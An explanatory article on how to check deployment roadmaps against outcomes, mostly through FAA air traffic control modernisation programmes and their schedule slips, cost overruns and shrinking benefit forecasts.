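# How reliable are industry roadmaps for deploying advanced automation at scale

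## What a deployment roadmap promises and how to check it

A deployment roadmap is a published plan that gives dates, and often costs and benefits, for bringing a technology into general use. Government agencies write them for air traffic control, carmakers write them for driverless vehicles, and AI companies now publish something similar for software that does office work. Many of the older roadmaps have passed their final dates, so anyone can compare the promises with what happened. A fair comparison takes some care because agencies revise their plans while the work goes on, and a phrase like "in place" can mean one working installation or several hundred.

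The readers of a roadmap are usually people with money to commit. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, issued an implementation plan for its modernisation programme in most years from 2008 until the pandemic. Congress needs such plans when it votes funds. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Air Traffic Control Modernization* (2023) that aircraft operators rely on FAA's deployment schedules when they decide whether and when to buy new equipment. If the ground system is then three years late, an airline that bought equipment based on the schedule has paid for something it can't yet use.

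Some roadmaps lack the detail needed to check them. FAA's 2022 *Airspace Modernization Roadmap Strategy* has near-term, medium-term and long-term goals, but GAO found no timelines or specific projects in it.

### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A date in a roadmap may be a forecast, a target or a commitment, and authors rarely say which. A forecast is what its author expects to happen. A target is a date or sum someone aims for, and it may be deliberately ambitious. A commitment is a target that someone has to answer for. The FAA's nearest equivalent to a commitment is a programme's baseline, which is the cost, schedule and scope that a council of senior officials has approved. The agency measures the programme against this baseline, and the programme's managers have to explain any overrun.

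A project's target date can differ from its forecast. In the 1990s FAA planned to commission a satellite-based landing aid, the Wide Area Augmentation System, by 2000, but moved the date up to 1997 because government and industry groups wanted it sooner. GAO's *National Airspace System* (2005) recounts that FAA then tried to develop, test and deploy the system within 28 months. FAA expected the software alone to take 24 to 28 months, so its own estimate barely allowed the new target. FAA's *Report on Air Traffic Modernization (NextGen)* (2021), written for Congress, attributes delays in one data project partly to schedules that followed FAA's milestones instead of the time the work needed.

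A tight target date may be a good way to put pressure on contractors, but it doesn't help an airline that planned around it. For scoring, a published date therefore counts as a forecast unless its author marked it as an aspiration or gave a range. The FAA's 2018–19 plan, for example, gave months and years for some programmes but only five-year phases "for planning purposes" for others. A delay of a few months is meaningful for the programmes with specific dates, but matters very little for those with five-year phases.

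### Air traffic control in brief

Air traffic control, which keeps aircraft safely apart and in a workable order, has the longest public record of such promises. In the United States, controllers in airport towers direct aircraft on the ground and within about 5 nautical miles (9 kilometres) of the airport. Controllers at approach facilities take over from there to about 50 nautical miles (93 kilometres) out, lining up arrivals and spreading out departures. Controllers at 20 en route centres direct aircraft between airports, at higher altitudes. A single flight passes through all three types of facility, so a new system often has to work in more than one of them before it is much use.

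For decades controllers located aircraft almost entirely by radar, which sends out radio pulses from the ground and picks up what comes back. With a newer method, Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), each aircraft determines its position by GPS and transmits it about once a second. This is more precise, but it works only if the aircraft carries the transmitter. Fitting users' aircraft with the equipment a new system needs is called equipage, and FAA does not control it the way it controls its own buildings. In its 2021 report FAA counted more than 7,000 commercial aircraft and more than 200,000 private and other general aviation aircraft to equip. FAA has required the transmitter in much of the controlled airspace since January 2020, but it left owners to decide whether the matching receiver is worth buying.

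Five programmes recur in the record:

- 1981: FAA begins carrying out the National Airspace System Plan, a replacement of facilities and equipment that it expects to take ten years.
- 1988: FAA hires IBM to build the Advanced Automation System, new computers and workstations for controllers.
- 2003: Congress starts the Next Generation Air Transportation System (NextGen), a move from ground-based radar towards satellite navigation and digital messages.
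- 2007: The European Union sets up a joint body to run SESAR (Single European Sky ATM Research), its counterpart to NextGen.
- 2025: The US government drops NextGen, as the trade publication AIN (2025) reported, in favour of what it calls the Brand New Air Traffic Control System.

### The checking procedure

A roadmap is best checked against the first published version of its promise, because the approved baseline, though official and precise, often comes late. In a review with figures to May 2024, GAO found that 11 FAA investments had taken an average of 4 years and 7 months to establish their baselines, and one had taken 6 years and 8 months. A score that starts at the baseline leaves out anything the agency told Congress or the airlines in those years. Audits can also start from a later plan. GAO's 2023 audit measured progress mainly against the plan of 2018–19, which suits a study of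 progress since 2018 but cannot show how far the dates had already moved since the original NextGen plan of December 2004.

The next step is to separate the five stages a new system can be at, which may be years apart. The Terminal Flight Data Manager is a good example because the FAA published its milestones one by one. The system gives tower controllers electronic strips for tracking each flight, in place of paper ones, and at the larger airports it also helps them schedule movements on the ground.

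| Stage | What has to be true | FAA's first date for the Terminal Flight Data Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The system works in a test | May 2019 |
| First site | One location handles real traffic with it | January 2020 |
| Last site | Every planned location has it working | September 2028 |
| Routine use | Staff rely on it for ordinary work wherever it stands | No milestone |
| Benefit | Savings of time, fuel or money arrive | No milestone |

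The first-site and last-site dates are more than eight years apart, and readers can easily mistake a press release about the first for news of the second. In a current example from the new American programme, *FAA Begins Replacing Floppy Disks in ATC Upgrade* (Ryan, 2026) reports that FAA has promised new information displays at 435 facilities by the end of 2028. The rollout began at five of them in November 2026, according to Airways' *FAA Begins E-IDS Rollout at First Five Facilities*. To meet the deadline, FAA has to finish roughly 17 facilities a month from then on. The first five show that the displays can be installed in a working facility, but they are weak evidence about whether FAA can keep that pace.

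The two lower rows of the table matter because installation does not guarantee use. FAA had connected ADS-B at its en route centres by the time of the 2018–19 plan. ADS-B lets controllers keep aircraft 3 nautical miles apart instead of 5, and FAA told GAO that 17 of the 20 centres were doing so in September 2023. Benefits can also lag. FAA counted the second phase of a project to modernise its aeronautical information as complete in April 2020, but a year later, in the data for its report to Congress, it still placed the benefits in the future.

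The next step is to write down the denominator, the price year and the scope before looking at the results. The denominator is the number of sites that counted as full deployment in the first plan, which can be hard to pin down afterwards. FAA's page *Terminal Flight Data Manager (TFDM)*, last updated in September 2025, says the system will be complete "at all 89 sites by 2029", but the next sentence links to the schedule for 49. Both sides of a cost comparison have to use the same price year, because a dollar bought less in 2005 than in 1995. A cut in scope can also look like a saving. FAA planned to install a flight-planning system called OASIS at 64 stations but stopped after 19 units, less than a third of the order, and GAO's table of cost changes shows the program $19.2 million under its original cost target.

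A check of a roadmap should also include a record of every rebaselining, which means replacing the baseline with a later one, after which the programme can count as on time again. This can be justified, since Congress may vote less money than the baseline assumed, or a pandemic may close the test laboratory, and managers need a schedule that people can follow. It becomes a problem when the old baseline is no longer reported. Rebaselining can also alter the list of sites. FAA had planned to connect ADS-B to the ground-surveillance systems of 44 airports by September 2020, and it reached 42. It then removed one of the missing two, Joint Base Andrews, from the programme's baseline, and later put it back with a date of March 2024. Anyone scoring the programme in between, against the baseline then in force, would have counted 43 planned sites.

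The last step is to mark unfinished programmes as unfinished. While a programme is still running, only its minimum delay is known, and its manager's current completion date is another forecast. Leaving these programmes out is worse than including them with their minimum delay, because the slowest programmes are the most likely to be unfinished at the time of the check.

### Three measures and an invented example

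With those facts in hand the arithmetic is short:

- Slippage ratio = actual duration ÷ planned duration, both counted from the start of the programme.
- Cost overrun = (actual cost − first estimate) ÷ first estimate, in constant prices.
- Benefit shortfall = (benefit forecast by a given date − benefit delivered by that date) ÷ benefit forecast by that date.

The ratio of actual to planned duration is a better measure of delay than a count of months, because a three-year delay is a larger failure on a five-year plan than on a fifteen-year one. A ratio of 1 means the programme finished on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as planned.

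Suppose a postal service starts a programme in January 2010 to put sorting robots into 100 depots. In 2013, with the work behind schedule, it rebaselines the programme, replacing the original targets with new ones. The figures in the table are in 2010 prices.

| | First plan (2010) | Rebaselined plan (2013) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Last depot working | January 2015 | January 2018 | January 2018 |
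| Cost | $200 million | $260 million | $260 million |
| Savings by the end of 2015 | $80 million | $20 million | $20 million |

Measured against the 2013 plan, the programme finished on time and on budget, completed every depot and delivered exactly the savings forecast. Measured against the first plan, it took 96 months instead of 60, a slippage ratio of 1.6. It ran $60 million over a budget of $200 million, or 30 per cent, and its benefits fell $60 million short of the $80 million forecast, or 75 per cent. The 30 per cent overrun understates the rise in costs because the postal service also bought fewer installations than planned. The cost per depot rose 62.5 per cent, from $2 million to $3.25 million.

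Critics can also overstate an overrun. Suppose the postal service actually paid $290 million between 2010 and 2018, which is equivalent to the $260 million once inflation is removed. A critic who compares $290 million with the original $200 million gets an overrun of 45 per cent, but the true figure is 30 per cent and the other 15 percentage points are inflation. Someone who scored the programme's schedule in January 2017, when depots were still waiting, should have recorded the ratio of actual to planned time as "at least 1.4", because 84 months had already passed on a 60-month plan.

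The same calculations can be applied to FAA's aeronautical information project. FAA approved it in August 2014 with a planned duration of 46 months and a cost of $51.8 million. It finished after 68 months at $68 million. The slippage ratio is 1.48 and the cost overrun, without adjusting the budget figures, is 31 per cent. The benefit shortfall can't be calculated because FAA had described the benefits as a list of new capabilities, with no amounts. This is common, so scorecards often lack a figure for benefit shortfall.

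### How a score gets flattered

Each step of the procedure guards against an error that has occurred in practice, and the FAA's own reporting provides a clear example of three of them.

The 2021 report to Congress ends with the statement that NextGen "remains on target to have all major components in place by 2025". According to AIN's *DOT Inspector General Report Faults FAA NextGen Progress*, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits FAA, found in 2024 that FAA's plan was to deploy each major system to at least one location by 2025. Most readers would have taken the statement to mean that the equipment would be working across the country by then. A patient reader could have discovered the difference in 2021, because an appendix to the same report gives May 2030 as the expected completion date of the Terminal Flight Data Manager. FAA did add that it would go on introducing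 further capabilities "through 2030 and beyond", but that hardly describes finishing the installation of a system already on the list.

In the 2004 case, the result depended on the baseline. FAA had set an annual goal of meeting 80 per cent of designated milestones for its acquisitions and keeping 80 per cent of critical programme costs within 10 per cent of budget. It met 46 of 51 milestones, or 90 per cent, and met the cost goals for all 41 systems they covered. These were real achievements for a single year, and GAO called them commendable. However, the milestones had been updated, so a project that had slipped by six years counted as a success if it met its newest date. When GAO compared 16 major acquisitions with their original targets, it found that 13 had missed them on cost, schedule or performance.

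The two counts cover different systems, which exaggerates the contrast between them. GAO picked its 16 from the largest acquisitions that FAA had not yet fully deployed by 2004. This excluded anything FAA had already delivered on time, so 13 in 16 probably overstates how often its projects in general went wrong. Even so, the 90 per cent does not show that FAA's projects generally went to plan, because it measures only whether FAA did in 2004 what it had recently said it would do that year.

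A change of scope can hide a delay, as the Terminal Flight Data Manager program shows. In June 2016, the FAA approved the program at $795.2 million, with deployment to 89 airports by September 2028. By 2021, the agency expected to finish in May 2030 and spend $73.8 million more, which it blamed mainly on the pandemic, along with a government shutdown and some new requirements. By late 2023, according to GAO, it had cut the list to 49 airports, with no plans for the other 40, which brought the expected finish forward by only three months, to February 2030.

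On the latest of those dates, the slippage ratio is 164 months ÷ 147, or 1.12, but this understates the delay because it compares the 49th airport with the 89th. FAA's original milestones put the 44th airport in July 2024 and the 66th in July 2026, so at an even pace the 49th would have come around December 2024, 102 months after the start. Using that date for the 49th airport raises the ratio to about 1.6. The interpolation is rough, and FAA may since have changed the order of the sites, but the first site also slipped substantially. FAA had planned it for January 2020 and opened it in October 2022, a ratio of 1.77. GAO describes that delay as two years, apparently counting from the end of fiscal year 2020, but it was two years and nine months from the month in FAA's own milestone list.

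The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General estimated that the total cost had also risen by nearly 20 per cent since 2016, to about $950 million. The average cost per airport rose from about $9 million to more than $19 million. Part of the increase per airport is unavoidable, because the software costs about as much to write for 49 towers as for 89.

The Inspector General's office also supplies the best argument in FAA's favour. The agency kept the large airports, which it expected to yield over 90 per cent of the monetised benefits in the original plan. The programme is therefore 45 per cent smaller by number of sites but less than 10 per cent smaller by expected benefits. If that forecast holds, the cost per dollar of benefit has risen by about a third at most, far less than the doubling in cost per airport. Both figures belong in the record, with a note that the 90 per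 cent is a forecast that depends on airlines taking part and controllers finding the displays usable, and that the auditors had doubts about both.

The programme is still unfinished. In fiscal year 2025, FAA approved the second version at Charlotte, which adds the full tools for managing traffic on the ground, and the system began operating at San Francisco, Oakland and Seattle (FAA, *NextGen Final Report 2025*, 2025). FAA had originally scheduled the approval for August 2021, so it came at least three years late. The number of airports may also fall further, because uncertain funding could lead to more cuts, as AIN (2024) reported from the same audit. In 2023 officials told GAO that they intended to set a new baseline. If that baseline is 49 airports by February 2030, and FAA meets it, the agency's annual figures will count the Terminal Flight Data Manager as delivered on time.

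## Comparing promised and actual dates and costs in American air traffic control

The FAA published its ten-year National Airspace System Plan in December 1981 and expected it to cost about $12 billion. The plan covered 80 projects, including new radars, computers, radio links and weather sensors. The agency hoped that by 2000 it would at least double its controllers' productivity and run the system with a third fewer technicians than in 1980.

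By 2005 the FAA had spent $43.5 billion on modernising air traffic control, according to GAO, and it planned to spend another $9.6 billion by 2009.

### The ten-year plan

The estimates for the years in between come from two GAO reports titled *Air Traffic Control*, one from 1988 and the other an annual status report from 1995.

| Estimate | Cost | Years covered | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's 1983 plan | $11.7 billion | 1982–1992 | 80 |
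| FAA's 1987 plan | $15.8 billion | 1982–2000 | 92 |
| GAO's own total, 1988 | nearly $25 billion | 1982–2000 | 92, plus related work |
| FAA's plan of December 1994 | $37.3 billion | 1982–2003 | 158 |

Part of the 272 per cent increase from $11.7 billion to $43.5 billion is inflation, because the figures are in current dollars. FAA also expanded the programme in 1990 to take in newer technology. For both reasons, the whole increase can't be counted as an overrun.

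Some of the additions still belong in the overrun. GAO reached its 1988 total by adding about $9 billion to FAA's figure, most of it for extra radars, communications equipment and other projects outside the original plan. FAA had acknowledged that it needed this work to keep traffic moving safely until the full plan was in place, so at least some of it was a cost of delay. Because the total doesn't separate the costs of delay from those of expanding the plan, it can't be used to calculate a percentage overrun, and individual projects are better evidence.

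The dates are easier to compare. GAO found 72 projects that appeared in both the 1983 and 1987 editions of the plan. Over those four years, the average first-site date slipped by 1.4 years and the average last-site date by 3.2 years, or almost ten months for each year that passed. The median delays were smaller, at zero for the first site and two years for the last, so at least half the projects had no first-site delay while a minority slipped badly. The comparison leaves out any slippage before 1983. FAA preferred the 1983 dates as a baseline because, one of its managers said, it had set the 1981 dates without an adequate understanding of the work.

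By 1995, the first sites of nine major projects were running an average of five years late. Costs had risen on seven of the 11 major projects that GAO could compare and fallen on four. The worst increase was for a switching system for controllers' voice communications, which went from $259 million for 25 units to $1.45 billion for 23. One of the four decreases was for a radar that detects wind shear near airports. Its total cost fell from $550 million to $381 million, but FAA had cut the order from 102 radars to 47, so the cost per radar rose by half.

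The FAA also had a clear success in these years. It replaced the main computers at all 20 en route centres for $416 million, 10 per cent less than its 1984 estimate, and finished within months of the planned date. It kept the old air traffic software, with modifications, and moved it to faster machines, which was far less ambitious than its next project.

### The Advanced Automation System

The Advanced Automation System was the most expensive part of the 1981 plan. The FAA wanted to replace the computers, software and workstations in towers, approach facilities and en route centres, and then merge more than 200 approach facilities and centres into 23. Controllers would get electronic flight strips instead of paper ones. Software added later would predict conflicts between aircraft and let controllers give airlines more direct, fuel-saving routes.

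IBM and Hughes Aircraft competed for four years on the design, and the FAA chose IBM in July 1988. *Air Traffic Control* (Dillingham, 1998), GAO testimony to Congress, describes how the estimates grew. The 1993 figure comes from the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Advance Automation System* (1998).

| Date of estimate | Cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1983 | $2.5 billion | 1996 |
| 1988 | $4.8 billion | 1998 |
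| Late 1993 | $5.9 billion | |
| 1994, before restructuring | up to $7.6 billion | as late as 2003 |

Li (1994), in *Advanced Automation System*, gave the same congressional subcommittee a different figure for the 1988 estimate, $4.3 billion. Li's figure excludes $436 million of research and development, which accounts for nearly all of the difference.

Much of the technical trouble began with a reliability requirement. The FAA wanted the key systems to be out of action for no more than three seconds a year, a 2,400-fold improvement on the two hours allowed for the equipment then in service. The software had to detect its own failures and recover without losing data, while carrying out hundreds of functions within seconds. IBM tried to meet this requirement with a very complicated design. By 1994 the workstation software for the en route centres had a "volatility" (a measure of how much code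 programmers add, change or delete) of 100 per cent, meaning that they had to rewrite every line once on average.

FAA also modified the contract more than 300 times in six years, and its officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that they had changed requirements with little regard for the effect on cost and schedule. In 1994 FAA and IBM had still not agreed on how controllers could keep working while technicians upgraded the software, and the proposed solutions cost about $350 million.

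The en route workstations were supposed to reach their first site in January 1994. IBM confirmed a 19-month delay in December 1990 and another 14-month delay in November 1992. Together these moved the date to October 1996. In March 1994 an FAA task force forecast a further delay of 20 months, with a range of 9 to 31.

IBM had made some progress. In one informal test, 62 consoles had to run for 25 hours, and they ran for 49. But the contract required 210 consoles to run continuously, and Li reported that almost 2,100 recorded software problems remained open. IBM classed about 800 of these as emergency, test-critical or high-priority problems. The FAA's manager for the workstations thought only 400 needed fixing before formal tests could begin.

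FAA broke the programme up in June 1994. The table compares the last-site dates in the 1988 contract with the position in March 1998.

| Part of the system | Last site, 1988 contract | Position in March 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between radars and en route computers | | In use at all centres since 1993 |
| En route workstations | October 1995 | Simplified version due May 2000 |
| Approach workstations | March 1997 | Cancelled; replacement due February 2005 |
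| Tower computers | July 1999 | Cancelled |
| Main en route computers | June 1998 | Cancelled; replacement due 2005 |

If FAA met its May 2000 date, the simplified en route workstations have a slippage ratio of 1.63, counted from the signing of the contract. That ratio is generous to FAA, because the product was much less than it had promised in 1988. The workstations kept the paper strips, and FAA relaxed the reliability requirement from three seconds of downtime a year to five minutes. The tower computers have no slippage ratio, because the project was cancelled and has no finish date. They should stay in the record as "never delivered", since leaving cancelled projects out of the average makes an agency look more punctual each time it cancels one.

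By May 1994 the FAA had spent $2.6 billion, slightly more than its 1983 estimate for the whole system, and only the link to the radars was complete. Dillingham calculated that later projects could use $1.1 billion of that work and that the other $1.5 billion was wasted. About a third of the $1.1 billion had gone into modernising the en route centres, which needed it anyway. Most of the rest had paid for hardware and software for the centres' workstations.

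The DOT Office of Inspector General came to almost the same totals, but this is weak confirmation because both calculations use a figure from FAA officials, that roughly 40 per cent of the workstation effort was reusable. FAA had never made a detailed count, and its property records listed only $49 million of hardware going to other projects or into storage. The $1.5 billion is best read as a rough figure. It also excludes the $655 million for four interim projects, which FAA added to sustain and improve the old equipment while controllers waited for the new.

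### STARS and its missing sites

For the approach facilities, the FAA tried a cheaper method. It planned to buy a mostly finished commercial product, the Standard Terminal Automation Replacement System (STARS), install it quickly and improve it later. The 1996 baseline cost was $940 million, with the first site due in December 1998 and the last of about 170 due in February 2005.

The FAA had compressed development and testing from 32 months to 25, which left controllers little time to try the equipment. When they tried it, they listed 98 concerns, including a pull-down menu that covered the positions of aircraft. On the old consoles, controllers could adjust many features with knobs while watching the screen, whereas STARS needed several keystrokes and a trackball. By February 1998 the software had grown to 50 percent more than the original estimate, and programmers at Raytheon, the contractor,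 were writing 130 lines of code per month of labour instead of the planned 240.

FAA suspended the rollout and worked through more than 160 additional requirements, which by its own estimate added three years and $500 million. Military controllers were using the original version and found it satisfactory, but FAA had bought it before finding out whether its own controllers would accept it.

In its 2012 audit GAO lists STARS as 20 months late, with a planned finish in October 2005 and an actual one in June 2007. The ratio is 1.17, one of the better results in the table. However, FAA had by then divided the programme into phases and cut the first phase to 47 of the 172 planned sites, so the ratio compares the actual end of the first phase with the planned end of the whole programme. The overrun is clearer in the cost per site, which rose from about $5.5 million in the original plan to $31 million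 in 2005, when FAA expected to pay $1.46 billion for the 47 sites. As with the Terminal Flight Data Manager, the fixed cost of the software accounts for some of that increase.

### Two audits of the wider record

The Advanced Automation System and STARS are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how FAA's projects generally turn out. The best evidence is two audits in which GAO compared whole groups of programmes with their first approved estimates.

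| | 2005 audit | 2012 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes examined | 16 of 55 | 30 of 83 |
| Basis of selection | Largest unfinished systems | Approved baseline |
| Cost above first estimate | 9 | 11 |
| Later than first date | 9, and 3 more with no date | 15 |
| Sum of cost increases | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Longest delay | 13 years | 14 years |

The 2005 sample was likely to include troubled projects, because GAO chose large, unfinished systems that earlier audits had discussed, and auditors tend to write about projects in trouble. The other 39 acquisitions had fewer problems, but 30 of them were purchases of ready-made equipment, such as a new landing aid to replace a worn-out one, so only nine were comparable to the 16 in the sample. FAA had changed the cost target for two of the nine, raising one by 15 per cent and lowering the other by 13 per cent. The project with the lowered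 target was another replacement of the main en route computers that left the software for later. FAA finished it two months early.

The 2012 audit gives a fairer picture than the Advanced Automation System alone, which would probably suggest a much worse record. GAO examined every air traffic programme with an approved baseline and compared its current estimates with those FAA first submitted to Congress. Of the 30 programmes, 19 had not risen in cost, including seven that had become cheaper, and 15 were on time or early.

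Three programmes accounted for 97 per cent of the $4.2 billion increase. WAAS, the satellite-based landing aid, was up by $2.0 billion, STARS by $1.8 billion and ERAM, a new computer system for the en route centres, by $330 million. The other eight programmes with increases had exceeded their combined estimates by only about 4 per cent. In 2011, therefore, most FAA programmes were staying within budget while the modernisation as a whole was running billions over. The overruns would have mattered much more to an airline waiting for satellite landings or a new en route system.

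The delays were spread more widely. The 15 late programmes were delayed by an average of 48 months, with a range from two months to more than 14 years. WAAS was 169 months late, and without it the average falls to 40. (The audit's table lists a four-month delay for an upgrade to the wind-shear radars, but the dates beside it are 45 months apart, and the 48-month average is correct only with the larger number.)

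The 2012 figures are probably still too favourable, partly because many of the programmes were unfinished. Of the 15 late programmes, 11 had completion dates after August 2011, when GAO took its cost figures, so their delays were forecasts. The "on time" group also relied on forecasts. It included ADS-B, for which FAA was still installing equipment at about 800 sites and which it expected to complete in 2014. Programmes can fall behind soon after approval. FAA approved a system of runway warning lights in January 2010 and within two years expected to finish it eight months late.

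The other reason is that failed programmes had dropped off the list. In 2005, three of GAO's 16 programmes had no completion date. One was a new generation of air-to-ground radios, whose first segment was still on the list in 2012, running five years late. The other two were a second satellite landing system, which FAA had sent back to research, and a digital link between controllers and pilots, which FAA had suspended. Neither was among the 30 programmes on the 2012 list, so neither could count as late. Anyone using these datasets for forecasting, as a later section does, has to add such cases back.

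### WAAS and the choice of starting point

WAAS corrects GPS signals so that pilots can use them to navigate and to land in poor visibility, even at airports with no landing equipment on the ground. After FAA shortened its development schedule to 28 months, the programme had trouble meeting a safety requirement that the system promptly warn pilots whenever its information might be misleading. FAA's certification staff hadn't taken part regularly in the design, and the agency was slow to see how hard the requirement would be to meet. In 2000 it brought in a panel of satellite navigation experts, who solved the problem.

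The FAA commissioned WAAS in 2003, six years after the accelerated target but only three after the original one. Half of the six-year delay therefore came from moving the target earlier, although the accelerated schedule also harmed the program by pushing the FAA to set milestones before the research was complete.

The cost overrun depends heavily on the starting point. FAA's first estimate, in 1994, was $509 million. It ended that contract, hired another company in 1996 and approved a baseline of $1.0 billion in 1998. In 1999 it also changed its accounting, moving the cost of leasing satellites into the capital budget. An analyst can therefore choose between two starting figures and two later ones:

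| First estimate | Overrun against $2.04 billion (2005, without leases) | Overrun against $3.01 billion (2011, with leases) |
|---|---|---|
| $509 million (1994) | 300 per cent | 491 per cent |
| $1.0 billion (1998) | 103 per cent | 200 per cent |

None of these figures is adjusted for inflation. The 2012 audit uses the pair in the bottom right. There is a case for starting in 1998, when the earlier contract no longer existed, but 1994 is the fairer start because airlines and pilots had heard the promise by then and a change of contractor didn't alter it. The comparison should also exclude the leases, since neither first estimate included them. The fairest of the four figures is therefore 300 per cent.

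The schedule slippage is just as sensitive to the choice of baseline. The slippage ratio for completion in September 2013 is 9.9 for a start in January 1998 and a planned finish in August 1999, but about 3 for a start in 1994 and a planned finish in December 2000. The figure of 9.9 is also suspect because FAA had divided WAAS into three phases. It had completed two by 2012, and the 2013 date was for the third. GAO treated WAAS as a single programme because FAA's investment plan did. By 2005, pilots could already use WAAS to navigate across the continental United States and to descend to 250 feet at all qualified airports there, 50 feet short of the final goal.

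### ERAM and the meaning of "on target"

ERAM (En Route Automation Modernization) was meant to replace the software as well as the machines at the en route centres, which FAA had twice avoided doing. FAA approved it in June 2003 at $2.15 billion, with the last of the 20 centres due in December 2010.

Two years later, it was one of only three systems among GAO's 16 still within their original targets, but GAO called it high-risk because contractors had to write more than a million lines of code. The Inspector General's office found that the code had grown by about 70,000 lines, which it considered modest, and FAA believed the contractor's reserve could cover the extra cost. These assessments were reasonable on the evidence of 2005, but FAA was only 24 months into a planned 90, and nobody had yet tried the system on live traffic.

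That trial took place around 2010 at the Salt Lake City and Seattle centres, usually late at night when few aircraft were flying. Controllers found that the system sometimes failed to hand an aircraft over to the next sector. It also lost flight data or attached it to the wrong flight. At times the centres had to go back to the old computers. FAA's laboratory tests had covered only a limited set of situations and missed the handover fault. FAA had allowed six to nine months for fixing problems at this stage, but that wasn't nearly enough, and in March 2010 it stopped all testing on live traffic.

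In June 2011 the FAA revised ERAM's budget and schedule, setting completion for August 2014. The projected cost rose by only 15 per cent, but the projected slippage ratio rose from 1.0 to 1.49. Reports by the Inspector General and by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, suggested that even the new figures might be too low. The FAA finished the rollout in March 2015, seven months later than the revised schedule, which brought the final ratio to 1.57.

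A mark of "on target" early in a programme therefore mainly means that the hard part hasn't started. The mark would have been more informative in 2005 if FAA had already run the software at a busy centre. ERAM also shows that a budget is a poor guide to a schedule, because a programme can stay fairly close to its cost estimate while its users wait four extra years. GAO found that the delay also forced FAA to postpone the baseline of its new digital link between controllers and pilots by about six months.

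### Digital messages, promised for 2005

Controllers and pilots talk by radio, and on a busy frequency they have to wait for a gap. A data link lets them send routine instructions as text. In 1999 the FAA approved the Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications programme at a planned cost of $166.7 million, with the last site due in June 2005.

A first version went into service at the Miami centre in October 2002 and ran for two years. It handled four kinds of message, including the one that tells a pilot to contact the next controller. The next version would have added messages about speeds, altitudes and routes. In April 2003, FAA's senior officials saw a revised estimate of $236.5 million, which covered only eight of the 20 centres. The total had risen by 42 per cent, but the cost per centre had risen from about $8 million to $30 million. FAA suspended the work because of the cost and because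 it doubted whether airlines could fit the equipment and benefit from it, and whether the link would work with ERAM. By 2005, similar systems were in use in Canada and Europe.

FAA later revived the idea as Data Communications, or Data Comm, which in 2012 it expected to cost about $3 billion. FAA deployed the service at airport towers first, ahead of its milestone. It aimed to have the first services at all 20 en route centres by September 2021, but eight centres were still incomplete in August 2023, according to GAO. FAA blamed its missed milestones largely on the pandemic, which had held up testing and training.

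Data Comm had one early result and one that was at least two years late against its own plan. By August 2023, en route data link had taken roughly four times as long as promised in 1999, and it still wasn't finished. Data Comm's managers should be judged against the program's own plan, because they inherited neither the old design nor its budget. The comparison with the 1999 promise is more useful to an airline that wants to know how long FAA takes to deliver a promised service.

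Data Comm was part of NextGen. FAA reported spending just over $14 billion on NextGen from 2007 to 2022. In 2018, it projected that the program would cost at least $35 billion by 2030, of which airlines and other users would pay about $13 billion. GAO found in 2023 that FAA hadn't updated its estimate of NextGen's lifetime cost since 2017, so the agency had no current total to compare its spending with.

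## Comparing promised and actual benefits

The FAA expected NextGen to return several times its cost, mostly by reducing delays, with smaller savings from shorter routes, fewer cancellations and fewer accidents. By the end of 2025 the agency had measured $13.9 billion of benefits. The office that first planned the programme had forecast more than $200 billion.

### Successive forecasts

The Joint Planning and Development Office, which brought together FAA, NASA and several government departments, produced a business case in 2007, according to GAO. In 2021 the DOT Office of Inspector General found that FAA's latest benefits forecast was over $100 billion below the planning office's original estimate. FAA's forecast at the time was nearly $100 billion, so the original must have been around $200 billion or more. The blog Just A Car Guy (2025) puts the original at $213 billion by 2025. A blog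 is a weak source for an exact figure, but the number is consistent with the Inspector General's finding.

The forecasts for 2012 to 2016 below come from FAA's *The Business Case for the Next Generation Air Transportation System* (2016), and the one for 2017 comes from FAA's 2021 report to Congress. Gilbert quotes the $36–63 billion range in *DOT OIG Report Highlights FAA’s Hits and Misses on NextGen ATC Upgrade*. The latest range comes from FAA's web page *Performance Reporting and Benefits*, updated in June 2026.

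| Forecast | Benefits | Period | Price year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning office's original | about $213 billion | to 2025 | unknown |
| FAA, 2012 | $106 billion | 2011–2030 | 2011 |
| FAA, 2013 | $182 billion | 2012–2030 | 2012 |
| FAA, 2014 | $133 billion | 2013–2030 | 2013 |
| FAA, 2016 | $161 billion | 2010–2030 | 2015 |
| FAA, 2017 | nearly $100 billion | to 2030 | 2018 |
| FAA, 2024 | $36–63 billion | to 2040 | unknown |
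| FAA, 2026 | $47–77 billion | to 2040 | 2025 |

Subtracting one row from another is misleading because the forecasts cover different periods and improvements. The fall from $161 billion to $63 billion, or 61 per cent, understates the real decline because the later forecast counts ten more years of benefits. The forecasts for 2012 to 2014 cover only future improvements, and the 2016 figure on the same basis is $147 billion.

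Differing price years also make the estimates hard to compare. AVweb's *What Happened?*, citing an Inspector General's audit of July 2025, gives the 2013 forecast as up to $199 billion, while FAA's table gives $182 billion. Consumer prices rose by about 9 per cent between 2012 and 2018, which accounts for the difference, so these are probably the same forecast in 2018 and 2012 dollars. If the $36–63 billion is also in 2018 dollars, it comes to about $46–81 billion in 2025 dollars, and the apparent recovery between 2024 and 2026 is just inflation.

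A forecast can also rise because the model changes. Between the 2014 and 2016 versions, the FAA lowered its traffic forecast and some schedules slipped, but the projected benefits of future improvements rose from $133 billion to $147 billion. The FAA had changed its simulation, which now showed NextGen preventing many more cancellations, worth $25.3 billion instead of $9.0 billion. The new simulation may well have been better, but the higher forecast did not reflect progress in the programme.

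### From minutes to dollars

The FAA measures a benefit by comparing flights at one site before and after an improvement, or flights with and without it over the same period. It adjusts for traffic, weather and the runways in use, which all affect delays. At Boston, for example, controllers got a tool for sequencing arrivals on runways that converge or cross. The FAA compared flight times with and without the tool between noon and 8 p.m., when the airport was busy, and then applied the savings to Newark, which had the same tool.

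The FAA then converts the time saved into money. Airlines save on crew, fuel and maintenance. For passengers, the FAA used the Department of Transportation's standard value of $47.10 an hour in 2015 dollars, an average of $36.10 for personal travel and $63.20 for business. If a new route saves one minute on a flight with 100 passengers, their time adds $78.50 to the total.

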